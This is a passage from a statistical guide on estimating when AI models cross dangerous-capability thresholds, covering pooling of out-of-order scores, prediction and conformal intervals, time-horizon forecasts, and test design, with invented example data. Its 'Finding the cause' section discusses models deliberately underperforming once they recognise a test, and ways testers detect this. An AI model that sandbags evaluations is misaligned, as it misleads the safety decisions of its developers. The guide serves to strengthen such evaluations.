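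The test does not show that the dip is noise either. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 11.7 points to a rise of 3.7. If the true scores were 21% and 17%, a test with 200 attempts per model would detect the drop only about 27% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,200 attempts per model.

Testers usually run this test because they have already noticed a dip, which makes the dip look larger than it is. Two models with true scores of 19% come out in the wrong order about half the time, and when they do, the average drop is 3.1 points. *Centered Isotonic Regression* (Oron and Flournoy, 2017) describes this as a conditional bias, because each score is unbiased on its own but the pair is biased when the two are known to be out of order. A tester can avoid the bias by giving both models new attempts and calculating the drop from those alone.

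If both models tried the same 200 tasks once each, comparing their results task by task can be much more informative than comparing their totals. This comparison uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. Suppose the smaller model alone solved 20 tasks and the larger model alone solved 12. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that favourable to the smaller one about 11% of the time. If the split was instead 8 to 0, the chance would be 1 in 256, which is strong evidence of a real dip on this set of tasks. Both splits are consistent with totals of 42 for the smaller model and 34 for the larger, so a reader needs the task-by-task results to tell them apart.

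### Pooling models that are out of order

Isotonic regression fits the never-falling curve that is closest to the measured scores. The standard method starts with the smallest model and moves up. Whenever a score is lower than the one before it, the analyst replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of attempts. If that average is out of order with a neighbouring score, the analyst pools that score too, and continues until the scores never fall. For success counts, the result is the never-falling curve with the highest likelihood. Wang and Peng prove that this also holds for normally distributed results, and show that the answer does not depend on where the pooling starts.

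In the invented data, only the scores at 24.5 and 25.0 are out of order. Pooling replaces both with 19%, so the fitted scores are 2%, 5%, 11%, 19%, 19%, 35% and 52%. The first tested model to reach the 20% threshold is now the one at 25.5 instead of the one at 24.5, a tenfold increase in compute. Only four more successes across the two pooled models would have raised their rate to exactly 20% and kept the crossing at 24.5.

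A tester can also use the fit to test the whole curve for dips. *Testing Monotonicity of Regression* describes such a test as a check of how well a never-falling curve fits, and credits a version for a fixed list of groups to statisticians writing in 1978 and 1988. That version compares the likelihood of the raw scores with that of the pooled fit. For the invented data, twice the difference in log-likelihood is 1.04. All of that comes from the one pair, so the whole-curve test adds nothing to the two-sample test.

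Joining the fitted scores with straight lines puts the crossing at 25.03. However, the flat stretch from 24.5 to 25.0 comes from the pooling, and few people believe that the true curve is flat exactly there. Oron and Flournoy's centred version places the pooled score of 19% at the average of the two scales, 24.75, and draws the lines from that point. This moves the crossing to 24.80, almost the same as the 24.79 from the logistic curve.

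Oron and Flournoy tested the ordinary and centred versions on simulated dose-finding studies with five doses and 20 to 80 subjects in total. On smooth S-shaped curves, when the two versions gave different answers, the ordinary version's mean squared error was 1.7 to 2 times as large as the centred version's. Centring helped less on staircase-shaped curves, and with 80 subjects the centred version did slightly worse than the ordinary one. An AI capability that arrives in jumps would look more like the staircase.

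### Intervals for a curve that never falls

In *Likelihood Ratio Tests for Monotone Functions* (2001), Banerjee and Wellner showed how to put a confidence interval around a curve that never falls, without otherwise assuming its shape. They mainly applied the method to studies that check each person once to see whether some event has happened yet. In *Confidence Intervals for Current Status Data* (2005), they extended it to the point where the curve crosses a threshold, and used it to estimate the age at which Austrian men become immune to rubella. The share of people who have become immune by a given age cannot fall as age increases, so the assumption is true by definition there, but for AI models it is a guess that scores never fall during training.

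To use the method, the analyst takes a candidate location for the crossing and fits the best never-falling curve that stays at or below 20% before it and at or above 20% from there on. The test statistic is twice the amount by which this restriction lowers the log-likelihood. The interval contains every candidate whose statistic is below a cut-off. With only seven tested scales, all candidates in the same gap get the same value:

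| Candidate location of the first crossing (invented data) | Test statistic |
| --- | --- |
| Above 23.5, up to 24.0 | 11.9 |
| Above 24.0, up to 24.5 | 0.25 |
| Above 24.5, up to 25.0 | 0.25 |
| Above 25.0, up to 25.5 | 0 |
| Above 25.5, up to 26.0 | 24.4 |

The usual 95% cut-off of 3.84 keeps every value above 24.0 and up to 25.5, as does any other cut-off between 0.25 and 11.9. The single-model limits gave the same range under the assumption that the true score never falls, so pooling hasn't narrowed the range, although it has changed the best guess.

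With many different scales, the statistic no longer follows the usual chi-square distribution. Banerjee and Wellner proved that it follows another fixed distribution, which does not depend on the curve, so the analyst does not have to estimate a slope. Banerjee (2007), in *Likelihood based inference for monotone response models*, extended this to a broad family of outcomes, including yes/no results and counts. Both proofs assume that the curve is rising at the crossing. *Confidence intervals for multiple isotonic regression and other monotone models* (2020) shows that the distribution changes where the curve is locally flat, so the standard cut-off is unreliable if progress stalls at the threshold.

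Assuming so little makes the estimate converge slowly. Errors in the estimated crossing shrink with the cube root of the number of attempts, so halving them takes eight times as many attempts instead of the usual four. The fit at any scale can only average over nearby models. A wider average has less noise but includes models whose true scores differ more from the one being estimated, so even the best choice of width reduces the error slowly as attempts are added.

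Banerjee and Wellner give a formula for the size of the error. Suppose a developer spread 1,400 attempts evenly over a very large number of models between 23.0 and 26.0, and the true curve rose at the crossing as steeply as the logistic fit, at 18 points per unit. By their formula, a 95% interval would extend about 0.35 on either side of the estimate. The logistic curve's 95% interval extends only 0.13 on either side, but it relies on the assumption that the true curve is logistic.

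This rate does not apply when many attempts share a few scales. Tang, Banerjee and Kosorok (2012), in *Likelihood based inference for current status data on a grid*, show that the error behaves differently depending on whether the number of scales is above or below roughly the cube root of the number of attempts. With far fewer scales, the error in each fitted score follows the normal distribution and shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. For 1,400 attempts the cube root is about 11, so seven scales are below it, though not by much. Tang and colleagues also prove that with so few scales, the measured scores of a rising curve eventually come out in the right order, and pooling no longer changes them. More attempts would therefore settle which tested models are at the threshold, but they would not locate a crossing between two tested models.

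One method in Oron and Flournoy's simulations joins the score limits at neighbouring doses with straight lines and finds where those lines reach the target. On smooth curves, its 90% intervals contained the true dose at least 96% of the time. On staircase curves, coverage fell from 93% with 20 subjects to 69% with 80, because the extra subjects narrowed the intervals but did not reduce the error from drawing straight lines across a step.

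A simpler method pools counts directly. If the curve never falls, the average true score of the models at 24.5 and 25.0 is at least the smaller model's and at most the larger model's. An exact upper limit on the pooled rate therefore applies to the smaller model, and an exact lower limit applies to the larger one. Pooling gives 76 successes in 400 attempts, which lowers the smaller model's upper limit from 26.3% to 22.5% and raises the larger model's lower limit from 12.8% to 15.8%, but both models remain undecided. The tester has to choose which models to pool before seeing the scores. *Valid and Approximately Valid Confidence Intervals for Current Status Data* (2018) uses binomial properties like these to build intervals with guaranteed coverage. It also reports that, in simulations, slightly relaxed versions were generally shorter than likelihood-ratio intervals and had coverage closer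 to the stated level.

### When the dip is real

All of these methods can give badly wrong results if the true score falls. Suppose the true scores at 24.5 and 25.0 were exactly the measured 21% and 17%, so that the curve had reached the threshold by 24.5. With 8,000 attempts per model and the same measured scores, the exact lower limit for the model at 24.5 would be just above 20%, enough to conclude that it had reached the threshold. But the pooled rate would still be 19%. The test statistic would be about 10 for a crossing above 24.0 and up to 25.0, and far higher for any lower crossing, so the likelihood-ratio interval would exclude the true crossing.

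More data makes this error worse, because the interval shrinks around the wrong answer. The error is also in the dangerous direction, since pooling the true scores can only move the first crossing later. Before that crossing, every true score is below the threshold. The fitted score at each of those scales is no higher than the best average of consecutive models ending there, so it is below the threshold too. Pooling also never moves the crossing past the sustained crossing, which is the first model from which every true score is at or above the threshold. With unlimited attempts, pooling therefore finds a point somewhere between the first and the sustained crossing, and a developer who wants the first crossing cannot tell how late that point is.

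Isotonic regression gives a reasonable point estimate when the developer has independent reasons to expect a rising curve, but it shouldn't be the basis for clearing a model. In the invented data, its estimate for the model at 24.5 would fall below the threshold mainly because a different model did worse.

### The running maximum

The running maximum is the highest true score among all models up to a given scale. It never falls, and it first reaches a 20% threshold at the same scale as the original curve, because the first model to score at least 20% also raises the running maximum to at least 20%. So it seems possible to replace a curve that dips with its running maximum and use the methods for curves that never fall.

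Nobody observes the true scores, and the running maximum of noisy scores is biased upwards because it keeps lucky results and discards unlucky ones. If two models both have a true score of 19% and make 200 attempts each, the higher of their two measured scores averages 20.6%, which is above the threshold. With five such models, the highest score averages about 22%. Charts that show only the best score so far have this bias. A developer can remove the bias from the latest record by retesting the model that set it and reporting only the new attempts.

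The running maximum of the invented scores is 21% at both 24.5 and 25.0, compared with 19% in the pooled fit. The running maximum keeps the score at 24.5 unchanged, while the pooled fit averages it down, so their estimates of when the threshold is first reached differ by a factor of ten in compute.

A valid alternative is to take the running maximum of the score limits. If all seven pairs of simultaneous limits hold, the true record at any tested scale lies between the highest lower limit so far and the highest upper limit so far. At 25.0, the record is between 13.8% and 29.7%. It might have reached 20% at 24.5 and must have done so by 25.5, which are the same bounds as those that allow for any pattern of scores.

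### Evidence that real dips occur

Larger language models can do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. In one early example, researchers negated ordinary multiple-choice questions. As models grew, their scores first fell below random guessing, because the models were learning to answer the question without the negation. On some tasks of this kind, still larger models then improved, giving a U-shaped curve.

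Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for such patterns within familiar benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They tested 56 models trained with roughly 10^20 to 10^24 arithmetic operations. They sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty and scored each model by the probability it gave to the correct answer, which reveals smaller changes than counting right answers.

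On the hardest questions, scores fell with scale and then rose. On the easiest, they rose, fell and rose again, as in the invented data. The two patterns roughly cancelled out at first, so the overall score barely moved until both groups were improving. Wu and Lo found similar opposing trends on five other tasks, including arithmetic and questions in Persian.

They suggest the hard questions contain distractors. One question asks which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to the answer that would be right without "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one. For the easy questions, they suggest an effect already known from neural networks, in which a model first overfits its training data as it grows and then recovers.

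Sorting the questions by difficulty could produce part of the pattern. Wu and Lo measured difficulty by the average score of the models below the point where overall accuracy takes off. If the smallest of those models guess almost evenly, every group starts near the same score, and any question that the middle-sized models happened to get wrong ends up in the hardest group. Scores in that group would then seem to fall with scale. Sorting the questions with half of the models and plotting the scores of the other half would test this.

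For a developer, the rise and fall on easy questions matters most. If the threshold were just below the early peak, the first crossing could come long before the sustained one, while the overall score showed nothing unusual. Plotting scores by task difficulty would show this. The fall on hard questions raises a different problem. On a test with four options per question, a 20% threshold would be meaningless because a model that guesses evenly already scores 25%.

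The study shows that dips can appear in many models at once, so bad luck in a single training run is an unlikely explanation. But the study is weak evidence about how often dips occur in tests of dangerous capabilities, because its models are small by current standards and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from carrying out a cyberattack.

### Finding the cause

Even an established dip in the score does not show that the ability has declined. The true score depends on the stated test conditions, including how the model behaves under them, so it can fall while the underlying ability stays the same or grows. Each likely cause calls for a different check:

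| Cause of the dip | Check | Does the threshold remain reached? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Give both models new attempts at the same tasks | Unknown until the new results arrive |
| Changed test conditions | Rerun both models with the same tasks, tools, grader and inference budget | Yes, if the smaller model passes under the planned conditions |
| Post-training that suppresses an ability | Count refusals, and test a version without safety training | Yes, and the larger model counts too if its score recovers |
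| Deliberate underperformance | Disguise the test, and fine-tune the model on correct solutions | Yes, and the larger model counts too if its score recovers |
| Real loss of ability | Try to restore the score with strong elicitation and fine-tuning | Yes for the smaller model, but not for the larger one |

The answers in the last column assume that the smaller model's score was genuinely at or above the threshold. If the model passed only because the test answers had leaked into its training data, for example, it never reached the threshold.

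Refusals are the easiest thing to check. The invented model at 25.0 failed 166 times. If 30 of those failures were refusals, it succeeded in 34 of its 170 real attempts, or exactly 20%. This is only a warning sign, because the model may have refused the hardest tasks. Testing a version without safety training is a better check. If that version passes, the ability is still in the weights, and anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to restore it.

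Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. It requires the model to recognise when someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness, and to have some reason to do badly. Running more attempts won't reveal it, because the model can do badly every time, but the tester can present the same tasks with and without signs of a test and compare the scores. If the tester compared only the totals, detecting a gap as small as the invented dip would again take about 1,200 attempts in each condition.

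The pattern of failures also helps show whether a model is hiding its ability. A model that has really become weaker would normally fail on difficult tasks first, so failures on easy tasks that smaller models almost always solve are suspicious. A multiple-choice score well below chance is also suspicious, because avoiding the right answer usually requires knowing it. But Wu and Lo's heat question shows that a misleading option can produce such a score in a model that isn't hiding anything.

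Fine-tuning on a few correct solutions can bring out an ability a model already has. It can also teach the task, so the tester needs to give the same training to a comparison model known to lack the ability. If the comparison model gains 2 points and the suspect model gains 15, most of the suspect model's gain probably comes from an ability it already had. If neither gains much, a real loss of ability becomes more likely, though the suspect model could also have recognised the training and continued to hold back.

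A developer who finds a real loss can say that the larger model is less capable, but the first crossing still counts. The developer also needs a test result for the larger model itself before clearing it. In the invented data, the upper limit on that model's score is 22.0%, so it too would need safeguards under a "cannot rule out" standard.

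## Forecasting the crossing for models not yet trained

A developer can investigate a dip between two tested models by testing both again, but it often has to arrange security and safeguards for a new model before training starts, when it can't yet test that model.

Suppose the developer in the invented example has trained only the three smallest models, at 23.0, 23.5 and 24.0, and is planning the one at 24.5. A logistic curve fitted to their scores crosses the 20% threshold at 24.39 and predicts a score of 23% at 24.5. The 90% confidence interval for the curve there runs from 13% to 37%.

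That interval describes the average true score of models trained at 24.5. The developer will train only one, and its true score may be above or below the average because of its data, its post-training or luck. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the result for that one new model. On the log-odds scale, at a distance d beyond 24.0, the variance it has to allow for is

V_a + 2d·V_ab + d²·V_b + σ².

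The first three terms are the error in the curve, and σ is the standard deviation of the models' true scores around it.

Three models are too few to estimate σ, so the developer has to assume a value. A value of 0.25 roughly matches the scatter beyond sampling noise in all seven invented scores, and is equivalent to about 4.5 percentage points at a score of 23%. Scatter affects the new model's score directly, and it also makes the curve less certain because the three models used to fit it may have been unusually good or bad. With both effects included, the 90% prediction interval for the new model runs from 10% to 46%.

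Running more attempts per model makes the two intervals differ more. With 2,000 attempts each and the same scores, an analyst who counts only sampling noise would get a confidence interval of 20% to 27%. The prediction interval would still run from 12% to 40%, because repeated testing does not reduce the differences between models.

Bryant and Liu (2026) warn in *Practical Scaling Laws* that bootstrap intervals cover uncertainty in the fit but not the scatter of a new run around it. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives 95% prediction intervals for benchmark scores and finds that their width comes mainly from this kind of scatter, not from estimation error.

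For safeguards, the relevant scale is where the upper limit reaches 20%. With 200 attempts per model, the upper limit for the curve reaches 20% at 24.15, and the upper limit for a new model does so at 24.01. A developer who accepts at most a 5% chance of leaving a capable new model unprotected therefore needs safeguards ready for practically any model larger than the one at 24.0.

### Why errors grow with distance

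The variance formula contains d², so an error in the slope matters more the further the developer extrapolates. But the formula assumes the curve has the right shape, and data from small models may not show whether it does.

In the invented example, the developer might suspect that 40% of the tasks are impossible under the test conditions. The score would then level off at 60% instead of rising towards 100%. A logistic curve with that ceiling fits the three smallest models just as well, and the two curves agree to within a tenth of a percentage point at all three scales. Beyond them, they separate:

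| Scale | Forecast, rising towards 100% | Forecast, levelling off at 60% | Later measured score (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24.5 | 23% | 22% | 21% |
| 25.0 | 42% | 35% | 17% |
| 25.5 | 64% | 47% | 35% |
| 26.0 | 81% | 54% | 52% |

The choice of curve hardly matters for a 20% threshold, which the two curves reach at a log10 compute of 24.39 and 24.43. It matters more for a 50% threshold, which they reach at 25.17 and 25.67, a threefold difference in compute. Both forecasts are good at 24.5 but badly wrong at 25.0.

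The formula that best fits existing training runs may not best predict more expensive ones. Bryant and Liu compared formulas for predicting a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. For small models trained on simple children's stories, their formula fitted the full set of runs slightly better than an older one designed for repeated training data. But when they fitted both formulas to the cheaper runs and predicted the most expensive ones, their formula's typical error was about 20% of the loss, compared with 8% for the older one. Their formula extrapolated best in 16 of 18 comparisons, but a developer with only the cheaper runs would not have known this case was an exception.

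### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bases the width of the interval on the errors a curve has actually made. In the simplest version, called split conformal, the analyst fits a curve to some of the training runs, predicts the others and sorts the sizes of the errors. With n held-out runs, the half-width of a 90% interval is the error in position

k = ⌈0.9 × (n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 held-out runs, this is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 4% and the curve predicts a loss of 2.00 for a new model, the interval runs from about 1.92 to 2.08.

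The method works because, if the new run is just like the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. So the error has at least a 90% chance of being among the k smallest, even if the curve is wrong or the errors aren't normally distributed.

A 90% interval needs at least 9 held-out runs, and a 95% interval needs at least 19. The seven invented models are too few even if the analyst uses none of them to fit the curve.

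Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, apply split conformal to loss forecasts and measure errors as ratios, as in the example above. They simulated data resembling results from Pythia, a family of openly available language models of different sizes, and predicted runs at larger scales. Ordinary 95% intervals from a least-squares line had joint coverage of 61.3%. Conformal intervals with a 90% target reached 89.7%.

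Joint coverage usually means that all held-out predictions fall inside their intervals. Ten independent, perfectly calibrated 95% intervals would all succeed only 60% of the time, so joint coverage of 61.3% is a serious failure for one or two held-out scales but not for ten. If the ordinary intervals covered only uncertainty in the fitted line, they would also miss too often because they left out the scatter of new runs.

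The conformal result is also better than its theorem guarantees. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi prove marginal coverage, which applies to one new prediction at a time. If three predictions were independent, their 90% intervals would all contain the true values only 73% of the time. The joint coverage of 89.7% must therefore be partly due to features of the simulation, such as errors that tend to occur together.

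A bigger problem is that the symmetry, which statisticians call exchangeability, may not hold. Exchangeability means that shuffling the held-out runs and the new run would not change the probability of the results. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, a 2021 blog post on Columbia University's statistics site, gives this as the main condition for conformal intervals. A model larger than every held-out run doesn't meet this condition if errors grow with scale. If errors are normally distributed and their typical size is twice as large for the new model, a nominal 90% interval would contain the result only 59% of the time. The guarantee works for errors of any distribution, but the new model's error must follow the same distribution as the earlier ones, which is uncertain when extrapolating.

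In the invented data, the curve fitted to the three smallest models misses by 2 points at 24.5. An interval based on errors of that size would be far too narrow at 25.0, where the same curve misses by 25 points.

Bryant and Liu partly address this by collecting errors from earlier extrapolations. They sort the runs by compute, fit the curve to the smallest 40% and predict the larger ones. They then raise the cutoff in steps of 5% until it passes 85%, refitting each time, and use all the resulting errors to set the interval. This makes the errors more like the one the developer could make in forecasting the next model. It doesn't restore the exact guarantee, because the same large runs contribute several errors each and the next model may be further beyond the fitted runs than any of them. In the furthest extrapolation they report, the largest model used only 5.4 times as much compute as the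 runs used to fit the curve.

Forecasting a model's loss is also different from forecasting its capabilities. A developer could apply the same method to the log-odds of success on a dangerous task, but would need forecast errors from enough earlier models, and few developers have tested that many under the same conditions.

### Forecasting the best models instead of the average one

For a regulator asking how much compute makes a dangerous model possible, the forecast should target an upper quantile of scores rather than the average. Several teams may train models with the same compute, and only one of them has to find a good recipe. The 98% quantile, for example, is the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed.

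In the invented data, the logistic curve fitted to all seven models reaches 20% at a log10 compute of 24.79. If true scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 in log-odds, the 98% quantile is about 0.51 log-odds higher and reaches 20% at 24.34. The best models would then pass the threshold with little more than a third of the compute an average model needs.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate such quantiles from about 5,000 existing model results and more than 2,000 new ones across six benchmarks. They plot each model's score after post-training against the compute used for its initial training, then fit an S-shaped curve that can't fall as compute increases. The fit penalizes a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which raises the curve until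 only about 2% of models are above it. At 10^24 training operations, the fitted quantile is 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

They also checked whether curves from one period still worked for models released in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A drop from 98% to 96% would mean that twice as many models as intended were above the curve. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

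Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept exceeding the old curve. In a related analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the 98% quantile for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. A regulator who used the early models to set a compute rule for mathematical ability would have missed almost all of this improvement.

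Zhang and colleagues limited their checks on later models to the range of compute that the two periods shared, to avoid extrapolation. Their results support using an upper quantile to estimate what next year's developers could do with today's compute, but they are much weaker evidence about models trained with ten times as much.

An upper quantile also has limits as a safety measure. It describes only the models that people happened to build and test, so a new training method could raise the capabilities models can reach without any warning in the data. About 2% of models exceed the 98% quantile by design. Estimating it also takes far more than seven models, since even among 50 only one would be expected above it. Sampling noise makes the upper quantile of the measured scores somewhat higher than that of the true scores. The estimated crossing therefore tends to be too early, which is safer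 than too late.

### Forecasting an ability during training

A developer may also want to know when an ability will appear during a single training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied this in very small language models trained on artificial languages. The ability was induction, which means noticing that a sequence is repeating and continuing it. Howe trained 30 models with the same settings but different random starting points, and induction appeared abruptly in each, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A model counted as having the ability once it passed a fixed score on two evaluations in a row.

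Before induction appears, the models develop an internal component that attends to the previous word. Howe used the formation of this component as a warning. Induction followed a median of 975 steps later, or about 15% of the training run. A warning based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but came only about 50 steps before induction.

Howe calibrated conformal intervals on 15 of the runs and tested them on the other 15. The intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the actual time in all 15 test runs, against a 90% target. Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tried it on new runs. The rule succeeded in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the training data, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

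Halving either the learning rate (the size of each training update) or the batch size (the number of examples per update) made the gap between alarm and ability about 2.3 times as long. An interval fixed in steps then failed, because the new runs were no longer exchangeable with the ones used for calibration. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportional rule, which predicts that induction will appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step number of the alarm. An alarm at step 5,000 would give an interval from step 5,550 to step 6,800. This rule succeeded in all 5 runs at a new learning rate.

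These counts are encouraging but small. The exact 95% lower limit on coverage is 82% after 15 successes out of 15 and 55% after 5 out of 5.

The alarm could also be false. Howe built a language in which looking back at the previous word was useful in itself, then trained ten models that could not learn induction, and the alarm went off in all ten. Requiring an early sign of induction in the model's behaviour as well removed every false alarm.

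Howe states that the work does not show that the method applies to frontier models. For most worrying capabilities, nobody knows of an internal component that forms before the capability appears. Developers usually train a frontier model only once, so they can't calibrate the interval on a set of similar runs or measure false alarms on runs that lack the ability. The paper has a single author, who kept the advance plans in a public code repository instead of registering them with an outside body. Its most useful lesson for large developers is probably to test a warning on models known to lack the ability.

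### Forecasting a date

Forecasts of dates often use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates each agent's horizon by fitting a logistic curve to its results, then fits an exponential trend to the horizons by release date. Release date serves as the scale variable, and the threshold is a chosen task length.

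A tenfold increase takes log2(10) = 3.32 doublings, so the wait is 3.32 times the doubling time. However, published doubling times differ by more than a factor of two. In January, METR (2026) reported three doubling times, each for a different starting year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives four months.

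| Trend | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models since 2024 (METR) | 88.6 days | 294 days |
| Four months (Newsroom America) | about 122 days | 404 days |
| Models since 2023 (METR) | 130.8 days | 435 days |
| Models since 2019 (METR) | 196.5 days | 653 days |

The choice of trend moves the forecast by 359 days, about twice as much as sampling error does. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or 355 to 535 days for a tenfold rise. The fastest and slowest forecasts in the table both fall outside that range. METR calculated the interval by resampling tasks and attempts, so it doesn't include uncertainty about which years to use.

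Later analyses give similar doubling times. A chart by Poleg, based on METR's results for 26 models, shows a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days overall. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The horizons themselves are less certain. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every model's horizon moved by the same factor, the time needed for a tenfold rise wouldn't change, but models would reach a fixed length, such as 160 hours, earlier or later. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 would shift that date by 157 days.

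In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths could lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. At the same doubling time, a 30% reduction would delay the crossing of a fixed threshold by 67 days, and a 60% reduction would delay it by 173 days.

A forecast can also exceed what the test can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A tenfold rise from 16 hours would reach 160, roughly a month of full-time work. METR's January task set could not confirm such a forecast, because only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

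*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update METR published in November. According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful. A doubling time based on automatically scored tasks is therefore a poor guide to when models will reach a threshold for research judgment.

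The exponential shape of the trend is an assumption. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The two forecasts from the three smallest invented models have the same problem.

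*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's January estimates, the horizon rose from under 4 minutes for early versions of GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a range that covers most of that easy stretch. A trend that includes those models may therefore forecast later crossings too early.

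Forecasts based on a capability index also depend on the choice of trend. METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on the company's own index, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A threshold that was a year away at the old pace would be 192 days away at the new one (range 130 to 243). Using the old trend would put the crossing 173 days later, a difference larger than the width of that range. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that progress before the change may have been unusually slow.

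Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from such indices greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the task length at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts about research work, but it doesn't show that the trend on METR's own tasks has slowed.

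A developer deciding when safeguards must be ready should plan around the fastest trend it cannot rule out. Under that trend, the time horizon rises tenfold in 294 days. Progress could speed up again, so 294 days is not a 95% lower bound on the wait. If the doubling time halved, the wait would be 147 days.

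## Choosing which models to test and when

A developer has to check any forecast against new tests. The choice of which models to test limits how precise the estimate can be, because more attempts on two tested models cannot show where between them the threshold was crossed. If a capability appears just after one round of tests, it goes unnoticed until the next.

### Test widely, then near the crossing

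If a tester can test at any scale, spreading the attempts evenly wastes most of them far from the threshold. *Two-Stage Plans for Estimating a Threshold Value of a Regression Function* (Tang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) analyses an alternative for curves that never fall. The tester first spreads some of the attempts over the whole range and estimates the crossing with isotonic regression. The tester then makes the remaining attempts in a narrow range around that estimate, and a second isotonic regression on the new results gives the final estimate.

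The half-width of the narrow range is proportional to n₁^(−γ), where n₁ is the number of first-round observations and γ is less than 1/3. The error in the first estimate shrinks faster, like n₁^(−1/3), so the range almost certainly contains the crossing if n₁ is large. The final error shrinks like n^(−(1+γ)/3), where n is the total number of observations. As γ approaches 1/3, halving the error takes about 4.8 times as many observations, compared with eight times for a single round and four times for a curve of known shape. Adding more rounds reduces the 4.8 toward four, but never all the way.

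The final error also depends on p, the share of the budget that goes to the first round. The error is proportional to [(1 − p)p^γ]^(−1/3), which is smallest at p = γ/(1 + γ). With γ close to 1/3, the best share for the first round is about a quarter of the budget.

Tang and colleagues recommend likelihood-ratio intervals over the more familiar Wald intervals, which extend a multiple of the standard error on each side of the estimate. Wald intervals require estimating the curve's slope at the crossing. On one wavy test curve, the true slope was about 0.28, but the estimates were usually around 0.75, which made the intervals far too short. Likelihood-ratio intervals don't use the slope and had good coverage on the same curve.

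One worked example estimated the horsepower at which fuel economy falls to 30 miles per gallon. The full data on 1,477 cars gave about 187. With only 80 cars, a single round gave a likelihood-ratio interval of 136 to 301, and two rounds of 40 gave a narrower one of 149 to 226. The two-round Wald interval, 205 to 221, was much narrower but did not include 187.

### What carries over to AI models

Two-stage designs assume that the tester can choose new test points freely. A developer can come close to this within one training run by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate stages. The developer can first test a few widely spaced checkpoints, then test more around the apparent crossing. However, a half-trained large model differs from a fully trained smaller one, and it usually hasn't had any post-training. Checkpoints therefore trace a different capability curve, which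 may cross the threshold later than the curve for finished models. The method also assumes that scores never fall as training continues.

Even with unlimited checkpoints, locating the crossing precisely requires precise scores. In the invented data, the measured score rises by 20 points per unit of scale between 24.0 and 24.5. At that slope, a model 0.1 below the crossing has a true score of 18%. If its measured score is also 18%, it takes about 1,150 attempts to bring its upper limit below the 20% threshold. For a model 0.05 below the crossing, it takes about 4,500.

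Without checkpoints, the developer can only move attempts between existing models. In the invented example, a first round could use a quarter of the 1,400 attempts, or 50 per model. If the tester allows a 1% error rate in this round and 4% in the second, three or fewer successes in 50 rule out a model. At the invented success rates, that would rule out the models at 23.0 and 23.5. The other 1,050 attempts could then go to the models at 24.0, 24.5 and 25.0, with 350 each. But the models at 24.5 and 25.0 would still be undecided, because their scores are too close to 20%.

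The tester also needs a rule for when to stop. Foo and Chang (2026) show in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* how an average over all cases can mislead. They studied a model that predicts infant deaths from US birth records. A rule based on all types of birth stopped after 141,345 births, mainly because most births were clearly low-risk. Among the types that might need referral to a doctor, 57% were still undecided. A rule that counted only those types had not stopped after 300,000 births. Similarly, only two of the seven models in the invented data are undecided, but they are half of the four that the tester has not ruled out.

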